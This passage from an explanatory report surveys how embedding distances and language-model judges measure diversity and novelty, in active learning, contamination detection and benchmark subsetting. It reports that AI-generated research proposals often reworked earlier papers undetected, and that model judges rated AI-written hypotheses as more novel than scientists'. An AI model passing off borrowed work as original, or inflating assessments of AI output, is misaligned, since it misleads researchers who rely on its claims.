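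Agreement also depends on the kind of text. When language models explained why statements such as "A shark interviews a fish" make no sense, both versions of the Vendi Score reached about 77%. When the models wrote sentences relating two concepts, both versions did worse, at 67.6% with embeddings and 59.8% without.

For images, the embedding's training affects what a score can detect. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) found that the information in an embedding depended strongly on how its model had been trained, and that DINOv2 allowed a much richer evaluation of image generators. They also found that no existing measure correlated strongly with human evaluations, but participants judged the images' realism, so this is not evidence about diversity. When Albuquerque and colleagues later asked about diversity, DINOv2 had no significant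 advantage over Inception.

The size of the differences between sets probably explains much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues dropped every pair whose reference ratings differed by less than half a point on a five-point scale, which removed the hardest cases. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), five doctoral students in AI each compared 100 pairs of sets of research proposals written by groups of language-model agents. The Vendi Score matched the majority's choice 87% of the time, and mean pairwise distance 81%. Different ways of organising the agents produced average Vendi Scores from 4.65 to 8.08, so many of the differences were probably easy to see. The results are close to the 80% agreement that Albuquerque and colleagues found for images when the gap was large.

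The format of the proposals may also have helped. Every proposal had a title, a background section, a hypothesis and a sketch of the method, which left little room for differences in layout or style. The students also had to judge the "diversity of research ideas", which is much more specific than diversity in general. Human judgments and embedding distances were therefore more likely to reflect the same differences than they were with the flowers.

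High agreement with people can also result from a test in which one method usually wins. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of two methods on 40 prompts and found that the Vendi Score's preference matched people's in 88% of cases. But people judged the new method's outputs more diverse for 35 of the 40 prompts, so a rule that always chose the new method would also have matched them 88% of the time.

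The figures also depend on whose judgment counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues used ratings by GPT-4o, partly because Tevet and Berant had found that people often confuse the variety of a set of texts with its quality. But when GPT-4o was asked directly which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second 87.0% of the time, even when the order was random. Zhang and colleagues therefore had it rate each set from 1 to 5, and averaged five ratings.

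Five people with linguistic training then judged 70 pairs of coherent sets. They agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on average. Agreement among the five was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The embedding-based Vendi Score matched GPT-4o 77.7% of the time on GPT-4-turbo's coherent sets, but it could match a person less often. The score and the person agree when both match GPT-4o or both differ from it. If the score's disagreements with GPT-4o are unrelated to the person's, the probability of this is 0.777 × 0.806 + 0.223 × 0.194, or about 67%. The true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 97%, depending on how much the disagreements overlap. The studies of images and research proposals avoid this problem by using people's judgments directly, but both compare the score with the most common answer among five people. The score would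 probably agree less often with a single user, whose judgments are less consistent than a majority's.

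## Novelty scores checked against human judgments of ideas and works

Unlike a diversity score, a novelty score for a single item may depend only on the distance to its nearest neighbour. If the embedding places a similar earlier item too far away, or the reference set doesn't contain that item, an old idea will look new. Researchers test novelty scores by asking people how new each item is and checking whether the distances rank the items in a similar order.

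### Research ideas and the published literature

In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested embedding distance as a measure of novelty on 93 research ideas. Experts had rated the ideas' novelty from 1 to 10 in an earlier study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, which compared ideas from language models with those from people. Liu, Shen and colleagues scored each idea by its distance from the nearest of 259,340 arXiv papers on AI, dated 1993 to 2024.

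The novelty scores' correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.333 for SPECTER2, 0.287 for E5 and 0.157 for SciNCL. SPECTER2 and SciNCL are embedding models for scientific papers that learned from citations, while E5 is a general text model. If scores and ratings both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.333 would mean that the scores put about 61% of pairs of ideas in the same order as the experts did, and a correlation of 0.157 would mean about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few ideas, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 0.14 to 0.50 for SPECTER2 and from −0.05 to 0.35 for SciNCL, so the ranking of the three embeddings is uncertain.

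The experts often disagreed. Two experts rating the same idea gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.236, compared with more than 0.8 when people judged the diversity of image sets on a named attribute.

Liu and colleagues also built a score from separate embeddings of an idea's problem, method and findings, which reached a correlation of 0.370 with expert ratings. They argue that this is close to the practical limit, given how much experts disagree. But they compared the score with the average of several experts' ratings, which is more reliable than a single rating. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.258 (the alpha for a numerical scale), the average of two has a reliability of 2 × 0.258/(1 + 0.258) = 0.41. A score that perfectly matched the experts' shared opinion would have a correlation of √0.41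 = 0.64 with that average, so disagreement explains only part of the gap between 0.370 and a perfect correlation.

### Known methods under unfamiliar names

One of the 93 ideas was to answer questions from conflicting evidence by "probabilistic opinion pooling", a classical technique from statistics and decision theory. The experts saw a known method in a new setting and gave it 5.67 out of 10, while Liu and colleagues' metric gave it 9.79. The closest method the metric found was in a 2015 paper on combining belief functions, with a similarity of only 0.635. Liu and colleagues attribute the high score to the proposal's wording, which differed from the older term "linear opinion pooling". The reference set may also have contributed, since it covered AI papers and much of the work on opinion pooling lies outside AI.

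Experts can also miss a borrowed method when they haven't been told to look for one. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents copied earlier work and to search for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals generated with Si and colleagues' software, four example proposals from their study, and ten papers by the AI Scientist, a system that automates research. The experts scored each document from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that its method matched that of one or two earlier papers step for step, and 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers.

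The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all 50). The study included no human-written documents, so it doesn't show that AI systems copy more than people do. Researchers may be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's, but the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

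Automatic checks did badly. The software that generated the proposals used a language model to search an academic database for up to 100 related papers, pick the ten most relevant, and compare each with the proposal. This check rejected only about 1% of proposals, and every document the experts scored 5 had passed a check of this kind. The software also used embeddings to remove duplicates, which cut 500 ideas per topic to 138, but that step compared the ideas only with each other.

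In a larger test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. They ran the database search on all of these and tried two other tools on a sample of 36: the commercial service Turnitin, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers partly by embedding distance. They found all three inadequate, although a proposal copied from one paper should be easier to catch than one that mixes several. OpenScholar's failure can't be attributed to embeddings alone, because it also searches by keyword and on the web.

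These findings also cast doubt on the expert ratings that Liu and colleagues used. Si and colleagues' experts, who scored ideas without presuming any copying, rated the language models' ideas as more novel than the human ones. Yet two of the four example proposals from that study turned out to rework existing papers. If a rater doesn't know of an idea's precedent, a low novelty score that correctly reflects that precedent will be counted as wrong.

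### What the rater already knows

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed scientists about hypotheses in their own area, where they know the precedents best. The team had language models write hypotheses from the question and background of a recent preprint, then sent five to the preprint's authors. The survey collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings, which included novelty on a scale from 1 to 9, from 5,259 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses.

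Bao and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, each rated by one scientist, and tested whether automatic measures could pick the one the scientist had called more novel. All the measures performed near chance, including embedding distance, the share of new word sequences, and how improbable the text was under language models.

Bao and colleagues' test was much larger than Liu and colleagues', but it measured each hypothesis's distance from the question and background given to the language models, not from the published literature. A hypothesis can be far from that text because it proposes a new mechanism or because it is off topic. The distance does not indicate whether other papers have already proposed the mechanism.

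Bao and colleagues found that embeddings carried some information about novelty when they compared each hypothesis with the rating scientist's own. Among hypotheses rated by the same person, those with a cosine similarity 0.1 higher were rated about 0.3 points less novel on a nine-point scale. The effect is small, but it fits Boden's idea of psychological novelty, since people found a hypothesis less new if they had already thought of something like it.

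Embedding distances matched human ratings much better when both compared an item with the same short list. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, studied AI agents that made up to ten successive attempts at a machine-learning competition. Three trained annotators rated 300 attempts from 0 to 4 for how much each differed in approach from the agent's earlier ones. For example, the rubric gave a 0 for changing the learning rate, which controls how fast a model learns. The annotators agreed fairly well (alpha = 0.724).

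The researchers embedded each attempt's plan and code with Qwen3-Embedding-4B. They also tried a concept-based method, in which a language model listed the techniques in each attempt and the score depended on how many were new.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the annotators |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as a judge | 0.732 |
| Distance to the nearest earlier attempt | 0.637 |
| Distance to the average of earlier embeddings | 0.589 |
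| New concepts, with partial credit for similar ones | 0.539 |
| Share of concepts that were entirely new | 0.508 |
| Mean distance to all earlier attempts | 0.503 |
| Cost of adding the attempt to a similarity graph | −0.329 |

The four distance-based rows use the same embeddings, so the large differences between them come from the formula. Suppose an agent tries a neural network, then four versions of a decision-tree method, and then goes back to the neural network. If the last attempt is 0.05 from the first and 0.40 from each of the others, its nearest-neighbour score is 0.05, but its mean distance is 0.33. A new approach that is 0.35 from all five earlier attempts would score 0.35 on both measures. Only the nearest-neighbour score clearly separates the new approach from the return to the neural network.

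A novelty score based on a very large reference set can be accurate for that set but still not match what a reader experiences as new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared the output of SmolLM2, a small language model, with its entire pretraining corpus. The embedding model GIST retrieved the 100 nearest passages, and a second model rescored them by comparing the texts piece by piece. The researchers then divided the highest similarity by the typical value for human-written text, so a score of 1 is about average for human writing and lower scores mean more novelty.

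One test of whether human judgment agrees with a novelty score used 149 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Both the basic version of SmolLM2 and the version trained to follow instructions had answered these questions correctly. One person saw each pair of answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the more novel or creative answer. The choice matched the score for 124 of the 149 pairs, or 83%.

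That figure comes from an easy comparison. Davydov and colleagues chose two models whose novelty scores they expected to differ widely, and in the examples they print, the answers with higher novelty scores are also much longer. Someone who preferred longer answers might have agreed with the score just as often. Davydov and colleagues also caution that the score may not match human judgments of novelty for other models or subjects.

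In one of their examples, the models were asked how many people were in their family. The basic model replied that it had no comment, which had a similarity of 4.18. The instruction-trained model apologised and explained that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, which had a similarity of 0.52. The apology counts as highly novel because the model learned it after pretraining, but it is familiar to anyone who often uses chatbots.

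### Images and everyday experience

People may judge a picture's novelty against everything they have seen. In *Estimating Image Creativity*, Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam (2026) asked 11 people to rate 45 images for novelty, defined as how new or unique an image feels compared with everyday life. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings in three ways.

The researchers trained two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on the ratings. Accuracy varied between 25% and 65% and training was unstable, which is unsurprising with only 45 images, even with 40 rotated copies of each. They also tried a method that looks for image patches unlike those in a collection of normal pictures. For this they used CIFAR-10, which contains only ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Images that people rated 1 for novelty had an average anomaly score of 0.64, while those rated 5, the highest average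 rating, had 0.51. Even a photograph of an ordinary plate would have no counterpart in CIFAR-10.

Finally, the researchers asked the participants how they had decided. Participants said they had considered whether the image was familiar or unique, whether its background was plain or real, and whether it looked real or artificial. The researchers put these criteria into a prompt for a model that handles images and text. The model's rating matched the participants' average exactly for 49% of images. In a second experiment, with 20 new raters and the same images, it matched exactly for 67%.

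Chhetri and colleagues also report a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The model scored 77% on it in the first experiment and 90% in the second. The 77% is only 10 points above the 67% that always answering 3 would score if the five levels were equally common. When the model rated how surprising images were, it matched people exactly only 13% of the time but still scored 76% on this measure.

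The study didn't test distances in modern image embedding models such as CLIP or DINOv2, so it's unclear how well they would have done. It also doesn't separate the benefit of the raters' criteria from the benefit of a more capable model. The criteria show that people weren't judging rarity alone, because an ordinary object against a real background could get a higher novelty score than the same object against a white one.

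### Style, subject and nonsense

An embedding reflects how a text is written as well as what it proposes. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have more original ideas about a subject after losing their knowledge of it. A stronger model developed each idea into a full proposal. The researchers didn't measure how far the proposals had moved from the original ideas, because differences between the two models' writing would usually have accounted for most of the embedding distance.

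Where distance was measured, it sometimes disagreed with the novelty judgments of a language model. For ideas about backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, the forgetful model's ideas lay significantly apart from those of the unaltered model, but the judge found no significant difference in novelty. Nobody collected human ratings, so it's unclear which measure was closer to what people would say.

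Bhushan and colleagues compared agents' solutions with 877 to 3,747 human solutions per competition. To try to remove differences in style, they first had a language model summarise all the code in the same way. They then used embedding distance to find the nearest human solutions, and GPT-5 rated the agent's approach against them from 0 to 4.

Even this procedure gave irrelevant solutions higher novelty scores. As a check, Bhushan and colleagues scored solutions that agents had written for a different competition with a different type of data. These averaged 2.39, compared with 1.42 for GPT-5's solutions to the right problem and 0.74 for gold-medal human ones. The researchers take the gap between 2.39 and 1.42 as evidence that the agents weren't just producing irrelevant solutions. But anyone who picked the highest-scoring solutions from a mixed pool would mostly get solutions to the wrong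 problem.

Nonsense can inflate novelty scores, as it did diversity scores, so Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers in their benchmark tests. For free text, which has no correct answer, they read 50 outputs from each of four models and removed the incoherent ones, up to 16% per model. The overall trends stayed the same, so nonsense hadn't produced them, but a nonsensical text could still rank as the most novel.

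### Language models as judges of novelty

A language model can compare an item with its precedents and assess whether the differences matter, which a single distance can't do. The best language-model judges did better than embedding distance in all three studies that compared both with human ratings, but some judges did worse.

| Items and measure | Embedding distance | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
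| Research ideas, correlation with experts | 0.157 to 0.333 | 0.034 to 0.425 |
| Scientists' hypotheses, pairs in the right order | Near 50% | 43% for a judge that scored each separately, 53% to 61% for direct comparison |
| Machine-learning code, rank correlation with annotators | 0.637 (nearest neighbour) | 0.544 to 0.732 |

More capable judges generally did better. On research ideas, GPT-5.2 scored 0.425, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.053. Asking Llama to reason step by step lowered its score to 0.034. On code, GPT-5 did best, and the smallest of the five judges did worse than nearest-neighbour distance.

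The models used as judges in Bao and colleagues' survey had trouble telling weak ideas from strong ones. They scored almost everything a little above the middle of the scale, while scientists used the whole range. Encouraging the models to give extreme scores barely helped. When two hypotheses get almost the same score, a small accidental difference decides which one ranks higher. Having the models compare the two directly avoids this, but their preferences changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

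Language models also gave higher novelty scores to ideas written by language models. DeepSeek-R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the scientists' own hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no evidence of such a gap in the experts' ratings. A developer who used these models to compare an AI system with human researchers could therefore wrongly conclude that the system was more original.

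GPT-5 did not favour its own code in this way. When Bhushan and colleagues compared its scores with those of DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5 scored another model's solutions more generously than its own. It also did not reward longer solutions. The task may have helped prevent these biases, because the judge had a detailed rubric and could see every earlier attempt. The ordinary judges in the survey had no such list of precedents, although the most accurate one could search the web.

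Training a model on human ratings worked better than prompting one. Bao and colleagues trained a language model on the scientists' preferences, and it picked the more novel of two hypotheses 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. They also found that two reviewers of the same conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The reviewers judged different material and rated overall quality rather than novelty, so their agreement rate isn't a strict limit on the model's accuracy.

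Language-model judges also need more computation than embedding distances, because they have to read each item together with everything it is compared with. That is feasible for ten attempts but not for thousands of human solutions, so Bhushan and colleagues used embeddings to choose the precedents and GPT-5 to judge them. They checked the judge against people only for comparisons among an agent's own attempts. When the reference set is large, the combined method still depends on the embedding, because the judge receives only the precedents that the search finds.

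## Selecting data by distance for labelling and testing

Researchers also use distances in active learning, to decide which examples deserve a person's time. The process has four steps:

1. Train a model on a small set of labelled examples.
2. Use a selection rule to choose a batch from a large unlabelled pool.
3. Have people label the batch, add it to the training set and retrain the model.
4. Repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

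Researchers can test a distance-based selection rule without asking people to rate novelty. They can train one model on examples chosen by the rule and another on the same number of randomly chosen examples, then compare their accuracy.

### Farthest-point selection on five photographs

Farthest-point selection, also called greedy k-center, repeatedly takes the item with the highest nearest-neighbour novelty score, adds it to the reference set and scores the rest again. Ozan Sener and Silvio Savarese applied it to the embeddings of neural networks in 2017, under the name Core-Set.

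Suppose five photographs lie along a line in the embedding. Two cats are at 0 and 1, two dogs are at 4 and 6, and a corrupted file showing only static is at 13. The cat at 0 already has a label. The table gives each photograph's distance to the nearest labelled one.

| Photograph | Position | Before first choice | Before second choice | Before third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | 0 | labelled | labelled | labelled |
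| Second cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First dog | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Second dog | 6 | 6 | 6 | labelled |
| Corrupted file | 13 | 13 | labelled | labelled |

The rule chooses the corrupted file, then the second dog, then the first dog. If the budget covers only one label, the labeller gets the corrupted file and the model gets no labelled dogs. A random choice would pick a dog half the time and the corrupted file only a quarter of the time.

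The rule chooses the corrupted file because it is designed to minimise the largest distance from any item to its nearest labelled neighbour. Labelling the corrupted file leaves a largest distance of 6, while labelling the second dog would leave 7. A rule that minimised the average distance would choose the second dog, which leaves an average of 2.0 rather than 2.2. In a pool of thousands, one corrupted file would barely affect the average but could still determine the maximum. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) also criticises k-center selection for often picking remote single examples.

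*Diversity-Based Active Learning* (Chilamkur and Hochbaum, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the average distance gives a tighter bound on the learner's error than the maximum distance does. Selecting by the average also did better in experiments, but finding the exact solution takes too long to be practical, and the fast approximations do badly.

### Groups of examples that a model can't learn

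Outliers in real data often come in groups. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) compared eight selection methods using four datasets and five models that answer questions about pictures. Three of the methods were versions of Core-Set, which measured distances between questions, between pictures, or between combined representations of both. None of the eight reliably beat random selection, and some did worse.

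To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the data and tracked its confidence in the correct answer to each question. In one large dataset, VQA-2, confidence stayed low throughout training for 25% to 30% of the examples. They inspected 100 of these hard examples from VQA-2 and from a second dataset, GQA, and all fell into recognisable groups. Some questions required reading a word in the picture or knowing what a symbol meant. Others were ambiguous, such as one asking what was on a shelf that held several things. They call such groups collective outliers, because their members resemble one another but differ from the rest of the data.

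In the five-photograph example, a second corrupted file near 13 would no longer look new once the first had a label. Core-Set, however, kept selecting hard questions after similar ones had been labelled, because the model never learned to represent them usefully and further examples still looked different from the labelled ones. Methods that select the examples with the least certain predictions also kept choosing hard questions, because the predictions for them stayed uncertain.

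When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly collective outliers, active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. But they needed labels for the whole pool to identify those examples, so the experiment helps explain the problem but isn't a practical way to fix it. Which examples are unlearnable also depends on the model. Current models can read words in pictures, so some of the questions that models couldn't learn from in 2021 might be useful now.

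In these errors, the distances reflected a real difference, not false novelty. A person would agree that asking what word is on a wall is a different kind of question from asking what colour a bus is. But labels for those questions didn't help the models.

### Changing the distance or the rule

Chilamkur and Hochbaum ran farthest-point selection on tables of measurements, using several kinds of distance. One was the distance between the raw measurements. Another was based on the predictions of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that each vote for a class. Each item's vote shares form a list of probabilities, and the distance between two items is the distance between their lists. The table shows accuracy with 400 labels on five of the 20 datasets, averaged over 100 runs.

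| Dataset | Random selection | Farthest point, raw measurements | Farthest point, predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.954 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Spambase | 0.927 | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| EEG Eye State | 0.749 | 0.708 | 0.767 |
| Ringnorm | 0.931 | 0.735 | 0.955 |
| Madelon | 0.589 | 0.588 | 0.568 |

Farthest-point selection using raw measurements beat random selection on nine of 20 datasets, lost on nine and tied on two. When it used predicted probabilities instead, it won on 19. Raw distances did badly on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset in which one class is spread about twice as widely as the other. The most remote points therefore come mainly from the wider class, which probably explains the poor result.

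The exception was Madelon, an artificial dataset with a lot of added noise. With so few labels, the random forest's predictions were close to guesses, so the distances between them were mostly noise. In a separate test that labelled half of the training data, raw measurements also did slightly better on the Phoneme dataset (0.893 against 0.889). The size of the gains elsewhere calls for some caution, because the 0.981 on Digits is higher than the 0.973 that Chilamkur and Hochbaum report for training on all the data, which is unusual.

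Changing the selection rule can help even when the embedding stays the same. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing the first examples to label, using seven text models and ten classification tasks. Core-Set consistently did worse than random selection. TypiClust, which looks for typical examples from different clusters, was most often the best rule for sets of up to about 250 to 300 examples. It helped most in sorting bank customers' questions into 77 kinds, and made little difference on a task with two classes. Its advantage also depended on the quality of the embedding.

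Another option is to filter the pool before measuring distances. In *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (Jung, Kang and Han, 2026), Core-Set reached 38.26% classification accuracy on a large image collection, about the same as random selection at 38.42%. The paper's own method first keeps the images the model is most uncertain about, then applies farthest-point selection to them. It improved a combined score for three tasks by 10% over random selection. The filter removes outliers that are easy for the model, but it would probably keep the unlearnable questions that Karamcheti and colleagues found, since those also make a model uncertain.

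Some distance-based rules have the opposite problem. In *DUAL*, Giouroukis, Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2025) examined a rule for choosing documents to summarise that favours those far from the labelled ones but close to the rest of the pool. This avoids outliers, but the rule could keep selecting similar documents from one dense region of the embedding. Their method avoids this by discarding the close neighbours of each document it chooses and adding some documents at random. It matched or beat the best alternative in their experiments.

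Random selection remains hard to beat. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites a study in which a purely diversity-based method needed as many labels as random selection, and *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) quotes a broad comparison of selection methods that reached a similar conclusion. A random sample contains outliers only in proportion to their share of the pool, whereas farthest-point selection selects them preferentially.

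### Different to a person, different to a learner

Distances between predicted probabilities can be useful even when they differ greatly from human judgment. Two emails with nothing in common have distance 0 if the classifier gives each a 90% chance of being spam. A person would call the second email new, but labelling it may not improve the classifier.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, measure diversity by what examples would teach a model. For each training example, they compute a gradient, which describes how the model's internal numbers would have to change to make the correct answer more probable. If ℓ(z) is the model's error on an example z, a small training step on z reduces its error on another example z′ by an amount roughly proportional to

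∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error. When two gradients point the same way, training on one example also helps with the other. The diversity score, called G-Vendi, takes three steps:

1. Compute every example's gradient with a small language model, and scale it to length 1.
2. Compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers, using a random projection that roughly preserves the dot products.
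3. Compute the Vendi Score from the compressed gradients instead of from text embeddings.

Two subtraction problems, one about a baker's rolls and one about a sailor's ropes, may have text embeddings that are far apart because their stories differ. But if both would change the model in nearly the same way, G-Vendi counts them as little more than one example.

Jung and colleagues trained more than 300 models on sets of examples that differed in diversity, then tested each model on benchmarks unlike its training data. For mathematics, the rank correlation between diversity and performance was 0.899 when diversity was measured with G-Vendi and 0.754 with a Vendi Score based on text embeddings. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the correlations were 0.893 and 0.841. Ordinary embedding diversity therefore also predicted performance fairly well, although it was not designed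 to predict what a model learns.

To separate the two measures, the researchers built two collections of mathematics problems. They made one from 10,000 original problems and 100 personas (descriptions of people that a language model used to vary the stories), and the other from 100 original problems and 10,000 personas. The table compares models trained on 10,000 problems from each collection. A performance of 100 would match that of a model trained on the full pool of 1.5 million problems.

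| Collection | Performance | G-Vendi | Vendi Score from text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of reasoning, few personas | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| Few kinds of reasoning, many personas | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |

The embedding-based score was higher for the collection that trained the worse model. With 50,000 problems, the two scores were almost equal (30.8 and 31.2), but performance still differed widely (63.5 and 42.1).

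The embedding can still be right about the problems, because the two scores measure different factors of variation and can suit different purposes. Someone choosing stories for a schoolbook might reasonably prefer the collection with more personas, because its people and settings are more varied. For a model learning mathematics, the kind of reasoning matters more.

A gradient-based score doesn't fully measure usefulness either. Because every gradient has length 1, a badly written problem or one with a wrong answer could raise the score as much as a good one. Jung and colleagues limited this risk by generating all the problems in the same way. When they built a larger dataset for general use, they kept only problems for which a majority of sampled solutions agreed on the answer.

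### Reworded test questions

Test designers often use distance to delete items that are too similar to others. Near-duplicates waste testing time and give one topic extra weight in the score. But the errors described earlier can lead designers to delete the wrong items. With a cut-off of 0.90, they would treat "administer the study drug" as a duplicate of "withhold the study drug" but keep both versions of the high-school question.

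Developers also search training data for copies of test questions, because a model that has already seen the questions will get an inflated score. Rewordings inflate scores too, because they still reveal the answers, though they may share few word sequences with the original questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 85.9%.

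The researchers then checked whether embedding search could find the rewordings. For three MMLU subjects, they mixed 100 pairs of original and reworded questions with 100 random pairs. The table gives the range of F1 scores across subjects. A perfect score is 1, and a method scores high only when it finds most of the rewordings and raises few false alarms.

| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
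|---|---|---|
| Shared sequences of ten words | 0 | 0 |
| English embedding model | 0.805 to 0.985 | 0 to 0.179 |
| Multilingual embedding model | 0.111 to 0.985 | 0.939 to 1 |
| Embedding search, then a language model as judge | 0.940 to 0.970 | 0.950 to 0.990 |

Embedding search usually handled English rewordings well, and the multilingual model also recognised translations. The lowest English score, 0.111, was for the multilingual model on US history. The model must have missed most of the reworded questions there, because false alarms alone could not lower the score below 0.667, the score for flagging every pair.

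Yang and colleagues found that no single cut-off suited every subject. A cut-off of 0.8 might work for abstract algebra but would miss rewordings in sociology, while 0.4 would raise many false alarms in algebra. Results also varied for computer code. The English embedding model scored 0.938 on programs rewritten in Python, but only 0.774 on programs translated into C.

People may also disagree about what counts as a copy. In one pair of arithmetic problems, the names and ages differ but the steps to the answer are the same. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such a pair should count as contamination. The second problem may be new enough to test arithmetic, but it is not new enough to test whether a model can find an unfamiliar method.

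Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. They searched all the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, and 1% of its initial training data. They used embeddings to find similar items and language models to judge whether these were duplicates.

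Cosine similarity was a useful but imperfect guide to duplication. Between 60% and 85% of the sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. For problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, the closest match was a duplicate only 28.4% of the time, but the researchers found a duplicate for 75.9% of the problems when they looked at up to 100 matches in each training dataset. Scoring problems by their closest match alone would therefore often have overlooked a duplicate in the training data.

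Standard filters missed nearly all of these duplicates. The best one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. For MBPP, a set of simpler programming tasks, a filter based on code embeddings with a cut-off of 0.8 removed 0.2% of the duplicates.

In training experiments, duplicates of test questions could improve accuracy more than merely similar items did. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on the closest non-duplicates from the corpus left it between 65% and 69%, but these had a similarity of only about 0.4, so the experiment didn't include very near neighbours. On a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and those made by one method lowered accuracy.

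### Choosing a small test set

Running a large benchmark is expensive, so researchers look for a small set of questions that gives nearly the same score. *CoT-Core* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods on 100 models. With 5% of the MMLU questions, random selection misestimated a model's full score by 1.5 percentage points on average, and farthest-point selection by 5.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, the errors were 1.3 points for random selection and 4.3 points for farthest-point selection. Farthest-point selection was more accurate with 1% of the questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where its error was 6.8 points, compared with 8.9 points for random selection.

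Choosing remote questions can distort a benchmark score. Suppose a benchmark has 90 ordinary questions, of which a model answers 80% correctly, and 10 unusual ones, of which it answers 40% correctly. Its full score is 76%. If half of the selected questions are unusual, its expected score on them is 60%. The extra weight on unusual questions biases an estimate of the average score, but it could help find failures.

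Pan and colleagues argue that embeddings reflect the wording of a question more than the reasoning it requires. They therefore had a language model work through each question, embedded the question together with the reasoning, and picked one central example from each cluster. With 5% of MMLU, this gave an error of 1.2 points, compared with 2.2 points for clustering the plain question embeddings and 5.3 points for farthest-point selection. Most of the improvement over farthest-point selection therefore came from changing the selection rule, although embedding the reasoning helped too.

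Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) argue in *DISCO* that the questions don't need to be diverse. Their method selects the questions on which earlier models disagree most, then predicts a new model's full score from its answers to those. On MMLU, it reduced the amount of testing by 99.3%, with an error of 1.07 percentage points. Two questions that look almost identical to a person could both be worth including if they separate strong models from weak ones.

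The method requires many earlier models' answers to the whole benchmark, so it can't help with a new benchmark. It can also miss failures that models share. If every earlier model gave the same harmful answer to a question, the method would rank that question last because the models didn't disagree.

### Reading coverage from spread

A test set has good coverage if it includes most of the kinds of case that matter. Developers sometimes argue that their tests have good coverage because they are spread out in an embedding. *A2Eval* (2026) reduces 24,519 test examples for robot-related reasoning to 3,781. It plots the selected examples on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings and takes their spread as evidence that the smaller set still covers the full range of capabilities. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) similarly treats a wider area on such a map as evidence that simulated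 help-seekers behave in more varied ways.

These inferences may be correct, but the maps alone can't establish them. Flattening hundreds of dimensions into two distorts distances and areas. Even in the full embedding, the spread could come from topic or wording. *A2Eval* also gives more direct evidence by sorting its examples into eight named capabilities and reporting the number in each.

Low similarity between tests can be misleading even without a learned embedding. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, using 500 tests for each of six behaviours. The average cosine similarity between tests of the same behaviour was between 0.02 and 0.05. But this measure compares weighted word counts, so two tests that share no words score 0 even if they describe the same situation.

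Consider a pharmacy chatbot whose developers want to test five behaviours:

- asking for a child's weight before suggesting a dose
- warning about drugs that interact
- sending suspected overdoses to emergency services
- refusing to alter a prescription
- admitting when it doesn't know

Their first test set has two questions about children's doses and two about drug interactions, all plainly worded. Suppose pairs of questions that test the same behaviour have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs have 0.5.

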